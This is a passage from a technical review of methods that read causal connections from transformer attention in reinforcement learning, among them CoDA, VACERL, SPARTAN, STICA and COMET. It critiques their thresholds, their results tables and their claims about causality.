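Attention beat derivatives in three of these five worlds, so the ranking that Hu and colleagues found by AUC does not hold everywhere. Removing the object worked best in all five, but it was also the method that Chuck and colleagues were proposing. Attention's error rate of 22% in the kitchen is well below chance, but it is compatible with the poor results that Armengol Urpí and colleagues got in a similar kitchen, because a single missed connection can make a whole recombined sequence impossible.

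### Why CoDA's own test looked so much better

Pitis and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for attention, while Seitzer and colleagues found AUCs below 0.5. Both results can be correct because the tests differed in several ways.

Pitis and colleagues scored all the connections in the graph together. With four shapes and one action, there are 20 possible connections to the shapes' next states, and only four of them start at the action. Each shape's connection to its own next state is always present, which may have raised the AUC. Seitzer and colleagues scored only the connection from the action to one object, so easier connections could not raise their result.

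In the block-pushing task, the transformer that Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained failed to find even the connection from an object to its own next state. Something about the transformer, its inputs or its training data must also be part of the explanation.

The inputs were simpler in Spriteworld, where four numbers give each shape's position and velocity. In pick-and-place, the full state has 25 numbers, including rotations and the gripper's state. The training data also differed. Pitis and colleagues used random actions and often reset the shapes to new positions, which breaks up accidental patterns. The kitchen demonstrations were full of such patterns. Armengol Urpí and colleagues added some random actions, but the attention weights still seemed to reflect the patterns.

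Rare interactions may have made some of the tests harder. In the worlds Hu and colleagues used, at most 3% of possible connections were active, so a network can predict well on average while ignoring interactions. But rarity does not explain the pick-and-place result, since the arm was in control in 45% of the test states.

The transformers also differed. CoDA's had one attention head per layer, and the version for Pong had two layers. Seitzer and colleagues used two heads and three layers for pick-and-place. Armengol Urpí and colleagues wrote their own version, with four heads and either three or five layers. Extra layers alone could be harmful, as they are in attention rollout, but none of these papers tested the effect of depth separately.

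The comparison by Chuck and colleagues is the most useful here because one team tested attention in every world. Attention's error rate ranged from 18% to 44% and was lower in both versions of Spriteworld than in air hockey or block pushing, so differences between research teams cannot account for all of the disagreement. Even in Spriteworld, attention did worse than CoDA's AUC of 0.97 would suggest. If the scores for true and false connections were normally distributed with equal variance, that AUC would correspond to an error rate of about 9% on a balanced test, but Chuck and colleagues measured 18% and 29% in the two versions.

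## VACERL: choosing the key steps of an episode by attention

CoDA and the methods that tried to improve on it start from a list of objects, such as a gripper and a cup. An agent that sees only images has no such list. *Variable-Agnostic Causal Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Le and Venkatesh, 2024) introduces VACERL, a method that uses attention to choose the variables. VACERL treats each pair of an observation and an action as a possible variable, keeps the pairs with the highest attention scores, and learns a causal graph over them. The agent then earns a bonus for repeating the steps in the graph.

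### The key-and-door task

The main test, called MG-2, has two small rooms with a locked door between them and a ball blocking the door. The agent has to move the ball out of the way, pick up the key, open the door, put down the key (it can hold only one object) and pick up a blue box in the second room. The only reward is 1, for picking up the box. The agent sees a 7-by-7 part of the map and has six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop and use. Each random seed gives a new layout, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps.

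An agent that acts at random seldom reaches the box, so it gets very little feedback to learn from. VACERL tries to find out from a few lucky successes which steps matter:

1. Let the agent act at random for 300,000 steps and store only the episodes that end in success.
2. Train a transformer to predict the last step of each stored episode from all the earlier steps. A step is an observation together with the agent's action.
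3. Score each observation-action pair by its attention weight. If a pair occurs more than once, keep its highest weight.
4. Go down the ranking, merging pairs that have the same action and observations with a cosine similarity above 0.9, until M pairs remain. These are the variable set.
5. Delete all other steps from the stored episodes and learn a causal graph over the M pairs.
6. Trace the graph back from the goal and give the agent a bonus for each step found on the way.
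7. Train the agent for another 300,000 steps, add its new successes to the store and repeat from step 2.

### From an attention matrix to one score per step

A transformer has many attention weights for each step. The paper takes its scores from the encoder, the part that processes the earlier steps, but doesn't specify how to combine the weights. A public notebook for the tutorial *Unlocking Exploration* (Le, Nguyen and Do, 2024) gives more detail, applying VACERL to FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The code averages the weights in the encoder's last layer over the heads and keeps only the last row of the matrix, which holds the weights that the last input step gives to all the input steps. The score leaves out the decoder, which makes the prediction and has its own attention weights on the encoder's output.

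The notebook computes these scores but doesn't use them to choose steps. It sorts the pairs by position on the map, then by action, and keeps the last 10. Positions are numbered row by row from the top left, so the notebook picks pairs from the lower part of the map, where the goal is, regardless of the attention weights. The notebook also gives the decoder the step it has to predict, so the transformer could copy the answer without using any earlier step. The paper's pseudocode does sort by attention score, so the sorting error may affect only the notebook.

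Keeping a pair's highest weight favours steps from short episodes. The weights in each row of the attention matrix sum to 1, so the average weight is 0.05 in an episode of 20 steps and 0.0025 in one of 400. A step with ten times the average weight in the long episode scores 0.025, which is half the average in the short one. This may sometimes help, since short successes contain fewer detours, but the ranking partly reflects episode length.

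Merging stops near-copies of one step, such as picking up the key from slightly different positions, from filling all M places. But cosine similarity can be high even when two steps differ in a small way that matters. If one observation is a list of 49 ones and another is the same except for a single zero, their similarity is 0.99. Picking up the key and trying to pick something up from an empty square could therefore count as the same step.

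### Learning the graph

Each ordered pair of steps has a number $\eta_{ij}$. The sigmoid function σ turns it into a probability that there is an arrow from step $j$ to step $i$. VACERL draws random graphs from these probabilities and trains a neural network to predict each step from the earlier steps that have arrows to it. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts the probabilities, with the aim of making useful arrows more likely. After repeating both stages, it keeps an arrow if

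$$\eta_{ij} > \eta_{ji} \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(\eta_{ij}) > \phi$$

where the threshold $\phi$ is 0.7 or 0.6, depending on the task. An arrow with $\eta_{ij} = 0.5$ has a probability of 0.62, so it would pass the lower threshold but not the higher one.

The paper's formula for adjusting the arrow probabilities seems to have the wrong sign. It changes $\eta_{ij}$ by $-\beta(\sigma(\eta_{ij}) - e_{ij})L$, where $\beta$ is the step size, $\sigma(\eta_{ij})$ is the arrow's probability, $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the sampled graph contains the arrow and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the prediction error. If the arrow's probability is 0.5, and the error is 1 with the arrow and 2 without it, then sampling a graph with the arrow raises $\eta_{ij}$ by $0.5\beta$ and sampling one without it lowers $\eta_{ij}$ by $\beta$. A helpful arrow therefore becomes less likely on average. This is probably a misprint, since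 the graph learned in the main task is mostly sensible.

The condition $\eta_{ij} > \eta_{ji}$ prevents two steps from each causing the other, but longer loops can remain. VACERL uses attention again to break them. According to the paper's appendix, it removes an arrow if the cause has a lower attention score than the effect. There is no obvious reason for scores to fall along a causal chain. If picking up the key scores 0.04 and opening the door scores 0.06, this rule deletes the correct arrow from the key to the door. (The paper is inconsistent about which index marks the cause. If the rule runs the other way, it deletes correct arrows whenever the cause has the higher score.)

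The bonus is larger for steps closer to the goal. For a step at depth $d$ in a tree of height $h$, it is

$$r_g - (d-1)\,\frac{\alpha\, r_g}{h}$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for reaching the goal. With the paper's values of $r_g = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, every step in the tree would earn more than 0.999, almost as much as the goal itself. The notebook instead multiplies the whole bonus by 0.001, so in a tree of five steps those next to the goal earn 0.0008 and those one level further back earn 0.0006. In the full method, VACERL also divides the bonus by the square root of the number of times the agent has met the step.

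### The settings

Nguyen and colleagues tuned several settings separately for each environment and acknowledge this as a limitation.

| Task | M | Random steps at the start | Steps between new graphs | Threshold for arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4 by 4 | 8 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.7 |
| FrozenLake, 8 by 8 | 16 | 15,000 | 8,000 | 0.7 |
| MiniHack (four tasks) | 20 | 500 to 10,000 | 2,000 to 500,000 | 0.6 |
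| MG-1, key corridor | 20 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 0.7 |
| MG-2, key and door | 70 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0.7 |
| MG-3, larger rooms with distracting objects | 110 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.7 |
| MG-4, three rooms | 110 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.7 |

Two tasks with a simulated robot arm used M = 20 and a threshold of 0.6. The similarity cut-off was 0.9 everywhere except FrozenLake, which needs no merging because its observations are just position numbers. For the arrow threshold, Nguyen and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 1.0. (At 1.0 no arrow could survive, since a sigmoid never exceeds 1.)

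The best M is hard to guess from the task. In FrozenLake, the shortest routes take 6 and 14 moves, close to the chosen values of 8 and 16. MG-2 requires only about six interactions with objects, but the chosen M was 70, which gives the graph stage 4,830 possible arrows to consider. Most of the 70 steps must therefore be irrelevant or repeat the same event from a different view.

### Tests of the attention scores and the graph

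Nguyen and colleagues found that in MG-2, after training on 4 successful episodes, the transformer attended to every action in the top-left square of the map, useful or not. After 40 episodes, the most-attended actions included picking up the key in that square and using it in front of the door. FrozenLake showed a similar improvement between 10 and 100 episodes. More data improved the attention maps, but the paper doesn't report how many of the necessary steps reached the top M, or how many random selection would have included.

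A second test varied M in MG-2. The agent's return changed drastically with M and was best at M = 70. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a small M leaves out necessary steps, while a large M gives the graph stage too many redundant ones. Finding the best M required training agents at several values, which would be difficult in a task where each attempt takes a lot of resources.

The third test compared bonuses based on the causal graph with bonuses based on attention alone. One agent earned a bonus from the causal tree, and another earned $\alpha$ times each step's raw attention score. Neither bonus was adjusted for how often the agent had met a step. The agent with the graph did much better, but the two bonuses also differed in size. A step with an attention score of 0.05 earns 0.00005, compared with 0.0006 or more in the notebook's example of a graph bonus and almost 1 by the paper's formula.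 A better control would have given the same bonuses to the same steps arranged in a random tree.

### Results over three runs

The main results are average returns multiplied by 100, so 100 means success in every test episode. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs. All the methods build on PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The count-based method adds a bonus for rarely seen steps. The attention baseline adds a bonus proportional to the raw score, this time with the adjustment for repeated steps.

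| Task | PPO alone | Count-based | Attention | Causal influence | VACERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4 by 4 | 66 ± 47 | 33 ± 57 | 32 ± 56 | 0 ± 0 | 97 ± 4 |
| FrozenLake, 8 by 8 | 66 ± 58 | 0 ± 0 | 59 ± 53 | 0 ± 0 | 96 ± 4 |
| MiniHack, room | 66 ± 57 | 99 ± 0 | 66 ± 57 | 33 ± 57 | 99 ± 0 |
| MiniHack, room with monsters | 77 ± 7 | 71 ± 11 | 76 ± 15 | 67 ± 13 | 85 ± 8 |
| MiniHack, hardest room | 61 ± 8 | 67 ± 3 | 65 ± 3 | 62 ± 7 | 68 ± 10 |
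| MiniHack, river | 42 ± 3 | 47 ± 7 | 42 ± 3 | 45 ± 4 | 46 ± 3 |
| MG-1 | 82 ± 2 | 85 ± 12 | 98 ± 2 | 66 ± 57 | 94 ± 1 |
| MG-2 | 9 ± 13 | 94 ± 4 | 48 ± 43 | 59 ± 51 | 90 ± 14 |
| MG-3 | 0 ± 0 | 69 ± 25 | 26 ± 46 | 0 ± 0 | 77 ± 3 |
| MG-4 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 29 ± 50 |

(The causal-influence baseline measures each step's influence on the final step, not an action's influence on an object as in the original method.)

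VACERL has the best average, or ties for it, on seven of the ten tasks, but some of these averages combine very different runs. On MG-4, the hardest task, its three runs have a mean return of 29 and a standard deviation of 50. Since returns lie between 0 and 100, one run must have scored about 87 and the other two about zero, so VACERL solved the task in only one of three runs.

The same arithmetic applies to the attention baseline on small FrozenLake, where 32 ± 56 means one run near 97 and two near zero. The comparison of 97 with 32 therefore rests on three successful runs for VACERL and one for attention. If the two methods were equally reliable and four of the six runs succeeded, VACERL would get three of those four successes by chance one time in five. VACERL's advantage over attention is more convincing across all the tasks than on any single one, although attention did better on MG-1.

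On MG-2, the simple count-based method did about as well as VACERL. VACERL's advantage was clearest in a version with a "noisy TV", an extra action that replaces the agent's view with random noise. The count-based agent got stuck watching the noise because every noise image is new. Of the methods tested, only VACERL did well both with and without the noise. But this doesn't prove that the transformer gave the noise little attention. VACERL rewards only steps that resemble a chosen one, and two random images almost never have a similarity above 0.9.

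In the robot tasks, the agent used steps from the causal tree as intermediate goals. When these replaced 70% of the randomly chosen goals in a reaching task, the agent began to learn after 4,000 episodes instead of 10,000. Replacing 90% made learning worse, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to too little exploration.

### Must the transformer attend to important steps?

Nguyen and colleagues justify the selection by arguing that the transformer "must attend to important steps to predict correctly". Small FrozenLake is a counterexample. On the standard map, there is a hole directly above the goal, so the agent can enter the goal only by moving right from the square beside it. Unless the ice is slippery, every success ends with exactly the same step. The transformer can predict this step perfectly with any attention weights, simply by always giving the same answer. (On slippery ice, even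 a perfect agent reaches the goal only about 82% of the time, so VACERL's return of 97 must come from the ordinary version.)

MG-2 has a similar problem. The last action is always to pick up the box, and only the agent's view at that moment varies. Every success includes picking up the key, so knowing that it happened doesn't help predict how one ending differs from another. Similarly, in the theory of Nichani and colleagues, attention moved towards tokens that helped predict the target, and a token that never varies carries no information about it. The transformer may still attend to the key, as it did after 40 episodes, for instance because the agent's view when picking it up also shows something about the layout.

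Other steps can predict the ending without causing it. The view one step before the end is usually very similar to the final view, so it predicts the ending very well even if the agent could have approached the box from another side. An early turn that shows the shape of the room could also help predict the ending, because the layout determines what the agent sees both then and later, but preventing that turn might not affect the agent's chance of success.

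Using only successful episodes makes it harder to tell such steps from necessary ones. Suppose the agent picks up the key in every success and 5% of failures, but turns left in every episode. Comparing successes with failures shows that the key matters more, but in the successes alone the two steps are equally common. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a causal graph of FrozenLake that could identify a move to the right as the cause of falling into the lake. VACERL can't learn this relationship because it discards every episode that ends in a fall.

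### What the graph stage can and cannot repair

The graph stage can correct some false positives. If an irrelevant step gets into the top M but doesn't help predict any step on the way to the goal, it should end up outside the causal tree and earn no bonus. The graph also puts the steps in order, which attention scores alone can't do.

VACERL can't restore a step that the selection missed, because it deletes such steps from the stored episodes before it learns the graph. If picking up the key falls outside the top M steps, for example, the graph can't have an arrow to or from that step.

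The graph stage also cannot reliably identify causes, because it too learns by predicting later steps from earlier ones. The agent's random actions at the start are a kind of experiment, since they don't depend on any hidden factor, but keeping only successes partly undoes this advantage. For example, either of two keys might open a door, and an agent might pick up each key independently half the time. Among the successes, the agent has the second key in half the episodes with the first key and in all the episodes without it. A graph learned from successes could therefore include an arrow between the keys, although neither affects the other.

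Nguyen and colleagues show a graph for MG-2 with several correct arrows, including those from picking up the key to opening the door and from opening the door to picking up the box. It also has an arrow from dropping the ball to picking up the box, which makes sense because the agent needs free hands. But it has no arrow from dropping the ball to opening the door, although the ball blocks the door. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes picked up the ball again after opening the door. Another possible reason is that the stored episodes include no failures, so none shows the agent stuck behind the ball. Nguyen and colleagues describe the graph as an approximation of the true one but don't report how many arrows are correct over repeated runs.

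### Graded credit instead of a cut-off

Some methods divide credit among all the steps in proportion to attention instead of selecting the top M. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) learn a reward function from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They train a transformer to predict the next state, average its attention weights over layers, and multiply each step's weight by the predicted total reward. If the total is 10 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the steps' target rewards are 5, 3 and 2. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the average normalised success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for the method this one builds on. Dividing the reward equally was less effective, so the attention weights contributed to the improvement. But when the preference judgements had no influence, the agent learned nothing from these targets.

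More recent methods also learn from failures. Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, train a model to predict the total reward of good and bad episodes, then credit each step with the model's output when attention to all the other steps is set to zero. The credit therefore depends on the step's value vector as well as its attention weight. With data from agents acting at random, this method beat training on the delayed reward in 7 of 13 settings and did worse in 2. *AttnSR* (2026) assigns credit by tracing attention back from the last step of a language-model agent's episode. The credit is positive if the outcome was better than average and negative if it was worse. Success on simulated household tasks rose from 91.2% to 97.1%, compared with 92.3% for a control that gave later steps more credit. Each figure comes from a single training run,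 and the control also lacked AttnSR's adjustment for how concentrated and consistent the attention was. *AttnSR* describes attention as a heuristic for relevance, not as evidence that a step caused the outcome.

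## SPARTAN: learning which connections to cut

CoDA and VACERL both train a transformer to make predictions, then decide which attention weights are large enough to indicate causes. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2025) argue in *SPARTAN* that this is unreliable in all but simple worlds, because training doesn't push the model to give causes more weight than other inputs. Their model, also called SPARTAN, instead learns during training which connections between objects to switch off. The remaining connections form its local causal graph.

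### Why accurate prediction does not fix the ranking

A transformer can predict a ball's path accurately as long as the paddle that hits the ball gets some attention weight. Training does not require that weight to be the largest.

Suppose a head has two inputs, a paddle and a scoreboard, and must output a number $x$ that describes the paddle. It can give the paddle a weight of 0.9 and a value of $x/0.9$, or a weight of 0.1 and a value of $10x$. In both cases, the scoreboard gets the remaining weight and a value of 0. The output is $x$ both times, so the prediction error is the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would select the paddle in the first case and the scoreboard in the second.

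Softmax adds to the problem because it can't give an irrelevant object a weight of exactly zero, so the network has to learn to ignore that object in some other way. If the object's position correlates with the outcome in the training data, the network may use it to predict the outcome.

The argument shows only that the ranking can be wrong. Only a very large value vector can offset a very small weight, and a network that starts from small random parameters may never learn one. CoDA's attention mask did rank the connections well in Spriteworld, and Lei and colleagues accept that thresholding may be enough in simple worlds where the model receives the objects' states directly. Nichani and colleagues' proof that attention settles on a token's parent is also compatible with the argument, since their simplified model has no trainable value vectors that could offset a small weight.

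### Switches, paths and a penalty

SPARTAN is a world model, meaning it predicts how a scene will change. It represents each object as one token, and the version used for the simulated worlds has three transformer layers.

In each layer, every connection between two objects has a switch. The model uses the query and key to calculate the probability that the switch is on, then randomly sets it to 1 (on) with that probability, or to 0 (off) otherwise. If the switch is 0, no information passes along that connection. This is called hard attention. In an ordinary transformer, which uses soft attention, every connection carries at least a little information. The switches depend on the current state, so the resulting graph is local.

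Like CoDA, SPARTAN multiplies the layers' matrices to include influences that pass through a third object. Let $A^{(\ell)}$ be the table of zeros and ones for layer $\ell$. The path matrix is

$$\bar{A} = (A^{(L)} + I)\cdots(A^{(2)} + I)(A^{(1)} + I)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, as in attention rollout. The entry $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the number of routes by which information about object $j$ can reach the prediction for object $i$. Suppose B takes in information from C in the first layer, and A takes in information from B in the second. There is then one path from C to A, although no switch connects them directly. If A is also connected to B in the first layer, there are two paths from B to A.

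An entry of zero means that object $j$ cannot affect the prediction for object $i$ while the switches stay as they are. CoDA's product of attention weights contains many small positive numbers, and someone has to decide which of them count. In the path matrix, every entry above zero is an arrow in the graph. (A change to object $j$ can still turn a switch on, for example by moving a ball into another's way, so a zero holds only for the current state.)

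Training then minimises the expected number of paths, on the condition that the prediction error stays at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[|\bar{A}|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{squared error}] \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $|\bar{A}|$ is the sum of the entries of $\bar{A}$. With four objects and three layers, there are 500 paths if every switch is on and four if every switch is off. The penalty cannot remove those four paths, which connect each object to its own next state.

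Lei and colleagues set $\tau$ to the error of a fully connected model. To enforce the condition, they minimise $|\bar{A}| + \lambda(\text{error} - \tau)$ and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ during training. While the error is above the target, $\lambda$ grows and accuracy matters more than the number of paths. Once the error is below it, $\lambda$ shrinks and the model starts closing connections. In their example training curves, the number of open connections first rises as predictions improve, then gradually falls while accuracy holds.

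Under this formula, a switch that opens one path is worth keeping on only if it lowers the squared error by more than $1/\lambda$, which is 0.02 at $\lambda = 50$. This replaces the threshold on attention weights with a cut-off on how much a connection improves the prediction. Training sets the cut-off automatically once someone has chosen $\tau$.

### How accurate the graphs were

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in three settings. The first was a version of Pong with four objects: the ball, two paddles and the score. The second was CREATE, a physics simulator in which balls bounce off walls, climb ladders and get fired from a cannon. The third used real recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, and the task was to predict the path of one vehicle from some 800 lines on the map and the past positions of about 50 vehicles.

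They scored each learned graph by its structural Hamming distance from the true graph, which is the number of arrows that have to be added, removed or reversed to turn one into the other. If the true graph has arrows from the ball to both paddles, and a model finds only one of these plus a false arrow from the score to the ball, the distance is 2. The table also includes a model that learns one fixed graph for all states. Lower numbers are better throughout the table, and prediction errors are comparable only within a row.

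| Setting | Graph distance: SPARTAN | Graph distance: ordinary transformer | Graph distance: fixed graph | Prediction error: SPARTAN | Prediction error: ordinary transformer | Prediction error: fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
| Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | – | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

SPARTAN and the ordinary transformer predict about equally well, but their graphs are very different, as we would expect from the argument about rankings. In Pong, the ordinary transformer's graph included an arrow from the score to the ball.

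Lei and colleagues gave the ordinary transformer an advantage in this comparison by using whichever threshold brought its graph closest to the true one. They point out that this requires already knowing the true graph, so nobody could do it in practice. Even with that threshold, the graph had more than six wrong arrows in a world of four objects, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the gap.

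These distances are harder to judge in absolute terms. In Pong, the ball influences both paddles at every step, while a paddle influences the ball only when they collide, and the ball influences the score only when it crosses a boundary. Most steps therefore have two arrows between different objects, and an empty graph would be wrong by little more than 2. A high enough threshold produces an empty graph, so the best threshold should have done at least that well. The distance probably also counts each object's arrow to its own next state. An empty graph would then be wrong by a little over 6 in Pong, and by at least 6 in CREATE, which has six objects. If so, the best threshold on ordinary attention was hardly better than removing every connection.

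SPARTAN's path matrix contains the arrows from each object to itself automatically. On the same assumption, a graph with only those arrows would be wrong by slightly more than 2 in Pong, compared with SPARTAN's 1.51. SPARTAN is still better, but by much less than the comparison with 6.37 suggests. (The count may also include arrows for altered rules, described below, which would change these estimates.)

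### Removing irrelevant objects

A second test measured functional importance directly. Lei and colleagues removed the objects that, according to the reference graph, did not influence the one being predicted, and recorded how much the prediction error changed. If a model used only the true causes, its error would not change. The table gives the average size of the change, in percent.

| Setting | Ordinary transformer | Fixed graph | Transformer limited to nearby objects | SPARTAN |
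|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1140.2 ± 15 | 22.2 ± 1.3 | – | 24.5 ± 4.4 |
| CREATE | 138.2 ± 5.6 | 73.6 ± 1.3 | – | 28.6 ± 1.7 |
| Traffic | 32.8 ± 0.4 | – | 25.5 ± 0.3 | 13.9 ± 0.2 |

In Pong, the ordinary transformer's error grew to about twelve times its normal size when irrelevant objects were removed. Lei and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to spurious correlations between objects. That is probably part of the explanation, but every Pong scene in training contained all four objects, so the model had never seen a scene with one missing. Removing an object from an ordinary transformer's input also raises the attention weights on all the others. The traffic results are better evidence of what the models had learned, because the number of vehicles varied from scene to scene during training. The transformer's error grew much less there, though it still more than doubled.

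The fixed graph did as well as SPARTAN in Pong, where the true graph hardly changes from step to step, but much worse in CREATE, where the graph does change. Yet its Pong graph was wrong by 5.42 arrows on average, compared with 1.51 for SPARTAN's. A model can therefore be robust to missing objects even if its graph is fairly inaccurate.

In traffic, limiting each object's attention to its nearest neighbours helped somewhat. This is similar to the distance rule Pitis and colleagues used for robot arms. But distance is a poor guide on a road, since a car far ahead in the same lane may matter while a close one in the opposite lane doesn't.

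The sparse connections also seemed to help SPARTAN adjust to new rules. The training data for the two simulated worlds included versions with changes such as added gravity, strong friction in the middle of the field or a disabled cannon. An extra token represents the change, and the penalty encourages the model to let that token affect few objects. Given five recordings from an unidentified version, SPARTAN searched for the token that best fitted them, without changing the rest of the network. It made smaller errors than an ordinary transformer retrained on the same recordings, both for familiar changes and for new ones. Searching for one token is easier than retraining a whole network, so the graph may not fully explain the advantage. But the fixed-graph model, which used a similar search, also did worse than SPARTAN in Pong and CREATE.

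### Where the method depends on outside help

SPARTAN receives objects that have already been identified. In Pong and CREATE, the simulator supplied a mask showing which pixels belonged to each object, and a separate network turned each masked image into a token. The traffic data came as a list of vehicles and map lines. With camera images of a real street, another system would have to identify the objects first, and its errors would carry over into the graph.

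The true graph is also uncertain for traffic, the most realistic setting. The labels there are people's judgements of which vehicles influenced the one being predicted. Lei and colleagues call these labels subjective and treat them only as a qualitative reference. The distances of 6.84 and 10.6 therefore measure agreement with human judgement, and the removal test for traffic depends on the same labels.

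There is no proof that SPARTAN's training finds the true graph, or that the data are enough to determine it. Suppose two balls always move in step, and a third reacts to only one of them. Either of the two predicts the third equally well, using a single path. The penalty will remove one of the connections, but nothing ensures that it removes the false one. The objection to ordinary attention therefore applies to SPARTAN in a weaker form, because the penalty removes connections that don't help prediction but can't distinguish a cause from an equally good predictor. In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) have since analysed a related problem, recovering the hidden parameters of a physical system with a transformer that has a similar penalty. They conclude that enforcing local causal structure is often necessary to identify the parameters fully. This supports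 using sparse local graphs, but it doesn't guarantee that SPARTAN's arrows are right.

The user also has to choose the target error. The error of a fully connected model is a sensible choice, but that model has to be trained first, and its error depends on its size and how long it trains. If the target is too strict, SPARTAN may never reach it and so never start closing connections. If it is too loose, SPARTAN removes real influences, starting with those that improve the prediction least. For example, it might cut a faint pull between two balls but keep a violent collision. Losing real influences is the worse of the two mistakes for data recombination, because a missed connection can create an impossible transition.

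A similar penalty works on language models. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, continued training models of up to 7 billion parameters until only about 0.4% of their attention connections remained, without increasing their original training loss. GPT-2 small computes 30,240 attention weights for a 20-token sentence, and 0.4% of those would be about 120. If so few connections are enough, the model could do without most of the connections in an ordinary attention map.

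However, the surviving connections do not necessarily identify the influential words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested sparse attention on three text classification tasks in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) and found only a weak relationship between each input word and the internal vector at the same position. Attention to a few positions therefore does not mean that only a few words matter. SPARTAN's path matrix partly avoids this problem because it follows every connection back to the original objects.

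### Selecting objects inside an agent

Two later designs build object selection into the networks that choose an agent's actions. The first is STICA, introduced in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026; first posted in November 2025). STICA learns to divide images into objects without supplied masks. A small network then gives each object $k$ a "causality score" $p_k$, the estimated probability that the object matters for the decision. One transformer chooses the agent's actions and another estimates future reward, and both use these scores to rescale their attention weights.

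Each of these transformers reads its answer from a special target token. STICA multiplies the target's attention weight on object $k$ by a score $p_k$, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the target's weights are 0.5 on the horizon, 0.3 on a button the agent should press and 0.2 on itself, and the scores are 0.1 for the horizon and 0.9 for the button. The new weights are 0.10, 0.52 and 0.38. Between two objects, the multiplier is $p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$. This is close to 1 when both scores are near 0 or both are near 1, so such objects can exchange information, but a relevant object receives little from an irrelevant one.

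STICA had the highest average return on eight navigation tasks, 12.38 against 10.20 for DreamerV3, the best of the four rival methods. Its clearest loss was on one of the simplest tasks, where it scored 13.63 and DreamerV3 scored 19.13. When Nishimoto and Matsubara trained STICA without the causality scores on two of the tasks, its performance fell substantially. The network that estimates reward then spread its attention over various objects, instead of attending almost exclusively to the target button or area as it did with the scores.

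These results show that the rescaling helps the agent learn and that the resulting attention maps look sensible. They are weaker evidence that the scores identify causes. Multiplying a weight by $p_k$ before rescaling is the same as adding $\ln p_k$ to the head's query-key score for that object before softmax. A causality score of 0.1 lowers the query-key score by 2.3, and the head can cancel this by raising that score by the same amount. Different causality scores can therefore produce the same final weights, although cancelling a score in every head of ten layers would be harder. Nishimoto and Matsubara say they use "causality" to mean dependency between tokens, not in the sense of causal inference.

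Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues used the same attention mechanism in COMET, an agent that plans by exploring a tree of possible future actions (*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, June 2026). They kept the name "causality scores" but cautioned that these are "learned object-relevance weights rather than independently identified causal effects". This caution fits COMET's training objective, which rewards correct predictions of the next state, the reward, the best action and the future return, but has no term that compares the scores with a known cause or penalises the agent for using too many objects.

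Across eight tasks, COMET had a higher average score than the other methods early in training, but results on individual tasks were mixed. It learned faster and finished with better results on two tasks where the agent has to find the odd object out, was about level on two others, and did no better than the other methods at lifting a block. Vakhitov and colleagues suggest that the network that divides images into objects sometimes merged the block with the background, and no causality score can separate them after that. They did not test COMET without the causality scores, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed to its successes.

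Some of the scores shown for individual episodes are clearly wrong. In a task where the agent pushes a square to a goal, the network that estimates future return scored a background object above the relevant ones near the end of the episode. In a shooting game, both this network and the one that chooses actions gave a high score to part of the background. In one of the two odd-one-out tasks on which COMET did best, the return network scored the agent and the target wrongly relative to the other objects, while the action network ranked the target highest at most steps.

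## What fixed cut-offs do to a set of variables

Most methods that turn attention into a set of variables require someone to choose a cut-off. Pitis and colleagues chose one for CoDA, Nguyen and colleagues for VACERL, and Armengol Urpí and colleagues for both CAIAC and their retest of CoDA's attention mask. The table compares how they chose.

| Method | Score | Cut-off | Basis for the choice | True connections needed? |
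|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDA, Spriteworld | Product of attention matrices | 0.05 | Accuracy and F1 on validation data | Yes |
| CoDA, Pong | Product of attention matrices | 0.02 | Inspection | No |
| CoDA retested on robot arms | Product of attention matrices | 0.15 to 0.3 | Success of trained robots | No |
| CAIAC | Causal action influence | 0.05 to 2.0 | Success of trained robots | No |
| VACERL, choice of steps | Highest attention weight of each step | Top 8 to top 110 | Tuning for each task | No |
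| VACERL, choice of arrows | Learned probability | 0.6 or 0.7 | Tuning for each task | No |
| Ordinary transformer in the SPARTAN tests | Attention weights | Best value found | Distance from the true graph | Yes |
| SPARTAN | Number of open paths | At least 1 | Target for the prediction error | No |

Choosing a cut-off without knowing the true connections often took a lot of computation. Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained 30 robots for each candidate value, so comparing five values would mean training 150. Task success is also an indirect guide, because the cut-off that trains the best robot may not select the most accurate set of variables.

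Enforcing sparsity during training still requires choosing a number. Lei and colleagues found that SPARTAN was sensitive to the weight on its sparsity penalty, and that too high a weight left the model with no connections. They therefore set a target for the prediction error instead of fixing the weight.

### What a cut-off of 0.05 keeps

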